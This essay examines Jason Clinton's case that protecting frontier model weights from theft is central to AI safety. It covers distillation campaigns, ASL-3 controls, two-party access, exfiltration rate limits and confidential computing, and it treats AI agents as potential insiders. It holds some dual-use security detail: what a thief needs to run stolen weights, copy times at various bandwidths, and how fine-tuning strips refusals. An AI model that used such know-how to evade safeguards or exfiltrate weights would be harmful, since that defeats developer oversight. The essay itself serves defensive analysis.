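# Jason Clinton's case that securing frontier model weights is central to AI safety

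## What are frontier model weights, and who is Jason Clinton?

Jason Clinton is the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. He joined in April 2023 as its first security chief. He has argued publicly that protecting the company's trained models from theft is part of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because a developer's safety work protects the world only as long as the trained model stays under the developer's control. Protecting a model means keeping its weights, the file of numbers that holds what it learned in training, away from criminals, terrorists, states and disloyal employees.

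That wording condenses remarks Clinton made on several occasions. He gave an early version in an interview with VentureBeat around the end of 2023. He said he knew that some people think Anthropic is concerned about its weights because they are valuable intellectual property. But he said the company cares much more about non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means keeping a powerful technology from malicious or irresponsible actors.

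### What the file contains

Claude and its competitors are neural networks, which are made of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the network, compare its prediction of each next piece of text with the actual one, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights determine how well the model performs. Running the model requires those weights, a comparatively short program and suitable hardware.

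VentureBeat described Claude's weights as a terabyte-sized file. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a terabyte holds about 500 billion weights. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and takes up about 140 gigabytes in the same format. Either file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Almost all the cost of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, comes before its weights file exists. The developer pays for chips, for collecting and cleaning data, and for the research that makes training efficient. RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote in a 2023 report on securing model weights, summarised by VentureBeat, that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites". A thief who took the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

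A thief would still need specialised processors to run the stolen weights. To answer questions at a useful speed, the model needs all its weights in the processors' fast memory. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen H100s, which means two standard servers with eight in each. A criminal group could rent or buy that many. Serving millions of users would take data centres, so the scale of the damage depends partly on who the thief is.

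### Four ways a model's abilities reach other people

Most people use a frontier model through paid access. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over an API, an interface between programs. The model runs in the data centres of the developer or of a compute provider, a cloud company that trains or runs models for others, and users receive only its answers. OpenAI explained in October 2023 that it gives outsiders its most capable models this way "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". (It did share the weights with Microsoft, its technology partner.) Under paid access all of the developer's safeguards apply: the refusals trained into the model, filters on questions and answers, usage monitoring and the power to ban accounts. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, the developer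 can fix the safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of days to weeks for this.

Distillation uses the same access to train a second model. Somebody asks the original model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy acquires some of the original's abilities, and its maker still has to pay for a training run, though a cheaper one. The weights never leave the developer, so protecting the file better doesn't prevent distillation, and the developer has to recognise the pattern of use instead.

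In an open release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2. Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in a 2023 policy brief that open-weight models counter market concentration, speed up innovation and improve transparency, and that the evidence of added risk was still "quite limited". But open release removes most safeguards. The downloaded file doesn't include the developer's filters, monitoring or bans, and although the model is still trained to refuse some requests, the downloader can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. For this reason, Anthropic noted that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the misuse tests the company requires of its more dangerous models.

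Anthropic stated in 2026 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Clinton had similarly told VentureBeat in 2023 that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. By June 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), he was warning that advanced AI hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within seven to ten months. Such abilities can evidently spread without anyone stealing weights, which limits what one company can achieve by protecting its own.

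Stealing the weights means copying the file without permission. "If an attacker got access to the entire file, that's the entire neural network," Clinton said. The thief then has a complete model and no supervision, like someone who downloads an open model. But the developer never decided that this model was harmless enough to release, and the thief is willing to break the law. The developer also keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. As a partial precedent, the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had meant for approved researchers, leaked in March 2023.

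### The Responsible Scaling Policy and ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stricter measures for more dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the measures in place in time. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now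 publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, as well as a roadmap of safety and security goals, and it publicly grades its progress towards those goals.

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic developed under the RSP and first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The protections are required for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule it out. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard is meant to make misuse through ordinary access harder, chiefly with filters against jailbreaks. The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the company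 introduced more than 100 new security controls to meet it. Consistent with Clinton's thesis, the deployment protections depend on the security protections, because a filter on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has used the term ASL only for protections it already has, and it has committed to maintaining or improving those of ASL-3.

### Who might steal the weights

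VentureBeat paraphrased Clinton as naming three kinds of attacker: opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and "highly-resourced nation-state operations". Opportunists move on if they find no easy way in, but a state can work on a single target for years and has the data centres to use the weights it steals.

Insiders, people whose position gives them access to protected systems, are a fourth kind. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, a talk to technology managers in Las Vegas, Clinton (2025) said that security teams plan for insiders by picturing the company's systems as an onion, with the most valuable assets at the core. The teams assume that an attacker who has taken over an employee or a laptop will work inward from the outer layers. He also counted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as insiders because they accumulate permissions much as employees do. Under its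 current policy, Anthropic likewise counts "humans as well as AI systems themselves" as insiders.

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers only part of this field, and it leaves out the most capable attackers.

| Attacker | Within the scope of ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
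| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |

Anthropic defines the "sophisticated" insiders in the last row by their access rather than their skill, so an engineer who can request an hour on the relevant systems qualifies. People disagree about whether compute providers' staff count as insiders. Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

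Anthropic's stated reason is awkward for Clinton's thesis. The company wrote that the weapons danger that first called for ASL-3 arises when large numbers of people get hold of an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many requests, than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the weights do not change the level of risk much. Anthropic is stricter about later dangers. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer be able to withstand theft by leading states and keep its own insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from causing catastrophic harm.

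### Clinton's career and his interest in the argument

Before Anthropic, Clinton spent more than a decade at Google. According to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, his last job there was to lead security for the Chrome browser's infrastructure and defend it against advanced persistent threats. These are well-funded groups, usually working for a state, that pick a target and stay hidden in its systems for long periods. He therefore came to model weight security with experience defending a large company against the kind of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard leaves out of scope.

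Clinton began at Anthropic as one of three senior leaders reporting to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When VentureBeat interviewed him, the company had about 300 employees, and he estimated that he spent almost half of his time protecting "that one file" containing the model weights. He was also responsible for physical security, compliance and detecting intrusions.

Sources from late 2025 disagree about Clinton's title because it changed around then. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) identified him as chief information security officer in April, and he still introduced himself that way in Las Vegas about a month after Anthropic published a threat report in August. The Stack reported that Anthropic had hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix for the post and that Clinton was staying on as his deputy. Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO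 Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets left Netflix after nearly four years, and the Billington CyberSecurity Summit gives his start date there as November 2021, so the change came around autumn 2025. Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage* (2026), an event announcement from May, lists Clinton as deputy.

In both posts, Anthropic has paid him to guard the asset whose importance he argues for. A security chief who persuades colleagues and governments that the weights matter globally can expect a larger budget and more influence. Anthropic also benefits, because security measures that keep out terrorists also keep out competitors, and outsiders cannot tell from the measures which group they are meant to stop. These incentives do not make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people without such a stake. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, had no model of his own to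 protect. He told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the models of 2023, but that, on a conservative extrapolation, the industry was not on track to protect the weights of models that would follow within a few years.

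## Why does Clinton say stolen weights would undo safety work?

Clinton has made his argument in pieces, in interviews and talks over three years. It has four premises, whose order and wording here are a reconstruction. Clinton himself has stated the first premise and part of the third. The clearest statements of the second and fourth come from Anthropic and from outsiders.

1. Future frontier models will be able to do serious harm in the wrong hands. (Clinton, 2023 and 2026.)
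2. The safeguards against that harm work only while the developer controls the model. (Reconstruction.)
3. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes monitoring and bans, and can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. (Partly Clinton, otherwise reconstruction.)
4. Nobody can recall a copied file. (Reconstruction.)

If all four hold, a single theft can cancel a model's safeguards for good, however much work went into them.

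### The evidence for each premise

In 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat only that the technology "could be bad" in the hands of the wrong actor. By June 2026 he had an example in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help repair software. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. According to Converge Digest, Clinton said the skill was an unintended by-product of training the model to write better code, and he expected every major model to acquire it eventually. If he is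 right, a developer cannot avoid the danger by declining to build a hacking tool.

The second premise has outside support. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk based on the RAND report, Lahav and Nevo say one reason to secure models against theft is to keep safety measures from being bypassed. The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that AISI found the safeguards on open-weight models, which nobody controls, easy to bypass.

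An incident from 2025 illustrates how control over a model helps its developer detect misuse. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a handful of cases. They worked through Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic exposed the campaign. Had they run a stolen copy in their own data centre, the company would have had no traffic to examine. Clinton came close to saying this in his Las Vegas talk. After listing ways criminals and states were using AI models, he said this was "only what we can see" from users of the company's API.

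Clinton comes closest to the third premise when he says a thief would have "the entire neural network." The premise needs qualifying because theft undoes the safety work only on the thief's copy, while the developer's copy keeps all its safeguards for everyone else. But if the thief is dangerous enough, the stolen copy may be the only one that matters.

Dario Amodei stated the fourth premise most plainly in a July 2026 post for Anthropic about open releases, where he wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". If a thief kept only one copy of stolen weights, police could in principle seize it, but nobody could ever be sure that no other copies existed.

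### How the argument changed from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 interview, Clinton worried that the weights file could be stolen and that attackers would soon find security flaws far more easily, though he connected the two worries only loosely. He guessed that within a year or two the world would go from Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly date for security fixes, to patching every day.

Clinton discussed cheap attacks in his 2025 Las Vegas talk but did not mention weights. He asked his audience to imagine an unskilled attacker spending a hundred dollars on API access to reproduce something as complex as the Colonial Pipeline hack, the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Such an attacker would not need stolen weights because he could pay to use the model. Clinton also compared AI agents with insiders, which bears on weight theft, although he did not draw that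 connection in the talk. He estimated that Claude was writing 80 to 90% of Anthropic's code. Agents that do so much of a company's work need wide access to its systems, and an outsider who took one over might get closer to the weights than most employees could.

He also argued that security teams are more likely to succeed at detecting misbehaving agents than at preventing every failure, because companies are deploying agents so fast. Prioritizing detection over prevention does not work for weights, because if nobody can recall a copied file, an alarm is useful only if it goes off before the copying is finished.

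The June 2026 keynote brought the two worries together. In its abstract, Clinton (2026) predicted that in two to five years software would stop shipping with security bugs, because every developer would run a Mythos-class model over the code before release. He called this "the permanent defender advantage" and wrote that it depended on "a single artifact", the model's weights. He warned that the advantage would shift to attackers "overnight" if the weights leaked, and that if customers could not rely on access to them, the world would turn to open-weight models. As a remedy, he proposed confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's operator.

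In 2023, Clinton wanted to keep a dangerous technology away from bad actors. Later he also wanted to preserve a lead that would let defenders repair the world's software. This newer argument claims a larger benefit, but it depends on an extra assumption. Software companies would still have the model after a leak and could still use it to find bugs, so the leak alone would only give attackers the same capability. To gain an advantage, attackers would have to exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them and get the repairs installed. That is likely while the world still runs on old software full of undiscovered bugs. Once those bugs are gone, a thief with the same model would find little to exploit. A leak would therefore do most of its damage before defenders have the advantage Clinton describes.

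### The critics of 2023

Clinton's critics in the VentureBeat article mostly had open releases in mind, but several of their objections also apply to theft. The Stanford and Princeton researchers wanted policymakers to ask about marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. For theft, the margin is whatever the stolen model lets people do that they could not do with the best downloadable model or through paid access. That margin was small at the end of 2023. Clinton conceded as much about the open models of the day, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first. So his argument was always about models that did not yet exist, and the lack of evidence in 2023 could neither refute nor support it.

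Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected to the vocabulary. He hoped the brief would reach policymakers who "discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium". Clinton's term "non-proliferation" also comes from weapons policy, and it is apt only if the first premise is true.

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to worry about leaks. He argued that people knew how to train models, the open-source community was catching up very quickly, and nobody could stop the spread of weights already in circulation. Three years later he looks half right, since the knowledge did spread and open-weight models have stayed close to the best closed ones. But they still trail, so the leading developers still have models worth protecting.

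The leak of Meta's first Llama model is evidence for the fourth premise, since Meta never got the file back. It provides little evidence about the first premise, because Llama was too weak for its leak to cause a catastrophe. Meta chose to publish the weights of a better model, Llama 2, four months later.

Falcon and Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also argued that openness improves security because anyone can look for faults and researchers get better tools for defence. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that faults in ordinary open-source software mostly harm the people who installed it, while open weights are likely to harm other people, such as the targets of deepfake scams. Her point also applies to stolen weights, because the victims have no say over what the thief runs.

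### Copying the abilities without the file

A different objection gained force in 2026, which is that developers can lose much of what they are guarding even if nobody steals the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

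Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, but the US government has since made a similar one. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

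The campaigns weaken Clinton's case in two ways. Distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic points out, so dangerous abilities can spread without anyone stealing the weights. The developer also has less control over access than the second premise implies. The companies bought access through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

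Distilling a model still yields less than stealing its weights. Amodei wrote in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Distillation can also be detected through the requests it sends to the model, whereas a thief who has the weights no longer sends any. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

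### How far behind are open-weight models?

Clinton's own forecast of seven to ten months raises the most awkward question for his thesis. Counted from his keynote on June 24, 2026, that period ends between late January and late April 2027. Converge Digest also reports seven to ten months as Anthropic's estimate of the existing lag. Counted from the announcement of Mythos on April 7, that lag would end earlier, between November 2026 and February 2027.

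Others had guessed earlier and later dates. In April, Alex Stamos, an executive at the security firm Corridor, estimated "something like six months" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which would mean October 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic calls Mythos "not a special model" and expects Chinese open models to have its abilities within a year and a half, so by October 2027.

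Measurements from the middle of the year supported the shorter estimates. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer exercises. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. For general ability, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January at four months.

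Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, was further behind. Its Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint assessment by the two institutes in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). One of the tests gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

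The newest evidence concerns GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released by early September. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models and is sympathetic to them, says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that this model crosses the threshold that Mythos set. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, is slightly lower. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of February or March, just before Mythos. The difference matters because Mythos was such a large jump. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that in November the testing company Vals found a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group.

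Open-weight developers have come close to Mythos, and by Lambert's account reached it, before the start of Clinton's forecast window. If anything, Clinton's forecast was too favourable to the closed developers.

It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his keynote. He expects defenders to gain a permanent advantage between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and open-weight models to reach Mythos's present ability by April 2027. By his dates, attackers will have such models for at least 14 months, and perhaps for more than four years, while companies still ship software with bugs. Keeping one model's weights secret cannot protect defenders for that whole period. They would need a succession of newer models, each better than what attackers can download, and the developers would have to guard every one.

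### What a few months are worth

The benefit of preventing a theft can be roughly estimated in months. Suppose open-weight developers need seven months to match a model after its release. A theft on release day then brings its abilities forward by seven months, and a theft five months later by only two. A theft before release gains the thief more than seven months, because the weights exist before the public hears of the model. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of weight security if the thief is a state that keeps the model secret, since its copy reaches fewer people than an open release would. But the state could also use the stolen model to improve its own and match the next release sooner.

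Defenders can do a good deal in seven months if the software is a browser that updates itself, but seven months is not long for other systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that many systems remain unpatched for months or years, and that the makers of open-source software and of the technology that runs critical infrastructure may lack both money and access to models like Mythos. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht said that a steady four-month lag would put the Americans "on a clock for every defensive operation", and that after four months every terrorist and rogue nation would have the same capability.

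People also disagree about how bad it is to lose the head start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware crews can.

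Lambert goes further and doubts that a leak of Mythos would have been a disaster. Some weeks before his October article, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had been available for over a month with little visible change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including one in the web programming language PHP, and some called it "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to lure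 people to the site, so finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack.

His comparison also has a gap, because GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic began giving Mythos to organisations that could use it to repair their software. A leak in April would have come before anyone had time to make those repairs. The calm in September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April. It may even be partly due to the extra time that Anthropic's restrictions allowed for repairs, though how much is unknown.

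The case for guarding weights is stronger for models that others cannot soon match, because stealing them brings the danger forward by more. How long that lead lasts depends heavily on policy. In the July post for Anthropic, Amodei asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation. If both succeeded, Chinese developers would fall further behind and stealing the weights would become the quickest way left to catch up, so weight security would matter more than it does today.

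A longer lead matters most where defence is slow. In biology, for example, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Seven months can be enough to repair a web browser, but not to prepare for an engineered pandemic. Guarding the weights helps against that danger only if no one else releases a comparable model before a defence is ready.

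## How would weights be protected, and are they like critical infrastructure?

In July 2023, three months after Clinton arrived, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, a short post on how it meant to protect its weights. Clinton ran security at the time and probably contributed, but the post names no author and its proposals are attributed only to the company. Anthropic wrote that developers must secure frontier models "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", and that it was still implementing its own recommendations.

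### Two-party control

The main recommendation was two-party control, which Anthropic compared to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. At many software companies, a senior engineer has permanent access to the servers that run the product, but under two-party control nobody does. An engineer who needs to work on a protected system requests access and gives a business reason, and a colleague approves or refuses the request. Approved access expires after a limited time.

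The rule protects against both disloyal staff and outsiders. A disloyal engineer has to deceive or recruit a colleague. An outsider who has taken over an engineer's account can't get access with that account alone, and requesting access alerts a colleague who can check with the engineer. The protection depends heavily on how carefully colleagues read the requests, and someone who approves thirty a day out of politeness adds little.

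Anthropic had automated this procedure for its weights by May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In 2023 the company wanted two-party control on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

### A chain of custody

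Controlling who can access the weights does not protect them if somebody has tampered with the software that handles them, so Anthropic also recommended two existing standards. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists good practices for writing software, such as preventing unauthorised changes to the code and checking it for flaws. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) covers the steps between the code and the finished product. A build system that follows SLSA issues a signed record of the code and components that went into a file, and anyone who receives the file can check it against the record.

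Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software, so both standards could apply to models with little change. Together they would give each model a chain of custody, so people could trace a running model back to its developer. A data centre could check, for example, that nobody had swapped the developer's model for an altered one. The chain of custody helps keep the weights secret only indirectly, by making it harder to slip a malicious component into the software that has legitimate access to them.

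Anthropic suggested using the government's purchasing power to spread the standards. A 2021 executive order had led to security requirements for federal software suppliers, and the industry invested heavily to keep its contracts. Most frontier developers rent computers from cloud companies that also sell to the government, so purchasing rules could reach nearly the whole industry before any law did.

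Anthropic had adopted both standards by May 2025. It also required cryptographic signatures on changes to sensitive code, and extra reviews for some of those changes. Claude helps review the routine ones, so one of the checks now involves an AI system, which Clinton would count as an insider.

### Slowing down the copy

At a San Francisco workshop in May 2024, Anthropic security engineer Keri Warr proposed a defence specific to weights, which is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. According to the summary of the talk in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), Warr's reasoning was that a large model takes up terabytes and stealing a small part of it is no use. The limit has to cover network traffic to every destination.

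A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, a common office connection speed. A theft that begins at midnight would be over before anyone comes to work. The same theft would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives defenders much more time to notice it.

The limit need not interfere with ordinary use, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A page of text is about 24,000 bits, so one megabit per second carries some 40 pages every second. But if a busy service has a group of computers sending out a thousand pages a second, the limit has to be at least 24 megabits per second, and at that speed copying out the terabyte of weights would take just under four days. The developer also has to move the weights between data centres now and then, and must closely guard the exceptions this requires.

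If copying takes weeks, Clinton's Las Vegas advice to put detection ahead of prevention can work for weights too.

Anthropic included such limits among its ASL-3 measures, but called them preliminary and more experimental than the rest. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that in May 2025 they were not yet that low. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

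Other ASL-3 measures are familiar to any security department. Staff computers run only approved programs, and decoy systems lure intruders into revealing themselves. At the time, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10% range anticipated in the standard.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption can protect weights while they are stored or sent between computers, but they have to be decrypted in memory for a processor to run the model. Whoever controls the machine, often a compute provider, can ordinarily read them while the model is running. People disagree about whether ASL-3 covers the provider's staff.

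Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Clinton called it "the control that protects the control" in the abstract of his June 2026 keynote. In security, a "control" is any protective measure, and the one he wanted to protect was a Mythos-class model that checks software for bugs. According to Converge Digest, he argued that developers need confidential-computing hardware to run advanced models safely in many different data centres.

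*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (an AI security company now called Irregular), sets out a reference design. The developer encrypts the weights and can then store the file with a cloud company that cannot read it. To run the model, the cloud company starts a program in a sealed environment called an enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents all other software, even the operating system, from reading it. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that an operator could use to watch the program.

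The enclave still needs the key to the weights, and to get it, must prove which code it is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and the software that started it. Any change to that code would change the fingerprint. The hardware signs the fingerprint with its own secret key. A separate key service then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the service sends the key to the weights in a form that only this enclave can unlock. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

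AI chips are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 can do this because it accepts encrypted weights and decrypts them internally. However, the design covers only the link between the main processor and one AI chip, not the connections among several chips. A frontier model needs those connections because it is too large for one chip.

The developer no longer has to trust every administrator at the cloud company, but it still has to trust several other things:

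- the hardware, which must measure the code correctly and keep its signing key secret;
- the enclave's program, which handles the decrypted weights and must not pass them on (Pattern Labs and Anthropic want each party to inspect the code, and to build it independently to check that the finished program matches);
- the key service, because whoever sets its rules decides which programs receive the key.

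The design also protects a finished model only while it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a badly protected backup can defeat it, and unless training also takes place in an enclave, the weights exist unencrypted on the developer's own computers beforehand. Confidential computing therefore mainly protects weights from people at the data centre, and the developer still needs two-party control for its own staff. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two of its five security levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states. Anthropic did not list it among its ASL-3 measures.

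### Are weights like a power grid?

In the 2023 post, Anthropic asked governments to treat advanced AI as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'", but only in how closely companies and government cooperate on security. It wanted AI developers to work with government as banks do, and suggested making the developers a special sub-sector of the information technology sector.

Such cooperation is well established in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes how CISA oversees partnerships in 16 sectors, with confidential discussions and centres where companies share information about threats. This part of the comparison holds up well because AI developers, though they compete fiercely, face the same foreign hackers, and a warning from one could prevent the theft of another's weights.

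The comparison to critical infrastructure is less helpful as a guide to what needs protecting. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Stealing weights causes neither, because the developer's copy still works as before. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes this definition and urges the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI includes model weights in the proposed sector, but argues largely from how much hospitals, banks, utilities and the armed forces have come to depend on AI.

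Others who compare AI to infrastructure also worry mostly about failure. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for "continuity of compute", meaning that data centres keep working through attacks and accidents. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that if a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, customers might lose power or water.

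The main aim in protecting weights is to keep them secret, while the main aim in protecting a power grid is to keep it running, and these aims often call for opposite measures. A grid operator wants spare equipment in many places and engineers who can get in immediately during an emergency, but a company guarding weights wants as few copies as possible and makes its engineers wait for approval. If the company suspects an intruder, it can shut down its servers and lose a few hours of business, which a grid operator can hardly do. A blackout can kill people, but engineers can restore the power, whereas nothing can make stolen weights secret again.

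Banks are a better comparison than power companies because they have to keep both their services running and their customers' data secret. AI developers increasingly need both reliability and secrecy. In his June 2026 abstract, Clinton worried about both leaks and customers losing reliable access to the model. Confidential computing would help with both, because it would let a developer keep copies of the model in more data centres without trusting everyone who works there.

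Clinton's 2023 term, non-proliferation, describes the purpose of secrecy better than the infrastructure comparison does, because the harm comes from what other people do with the technology and the spread may be irreversible. But weights differ from the uranium or plutonium a bomb maker needs, which is scarce, hard to produce and possible for inspectors to count. A thief can copy weights endlessly, and rivals can train a similar model within months. The infrastructure comparison is useful for deciding how companies and agencies should work together, and the weapons comparison for deciding what they should prevent.

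### What governments have done

The United States had not made AI a critical infrastructure sector by August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Designation would give companies access to federal threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected frontier models to be covered one day, but predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who used to run CISA's risk management centre, also expected designation eventually, and said the existing sectors functioned in ways that were "all over the place". A programme introduced in July may be quicker, because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

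Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation covers the buildings where models run, but not the companies that develop them.

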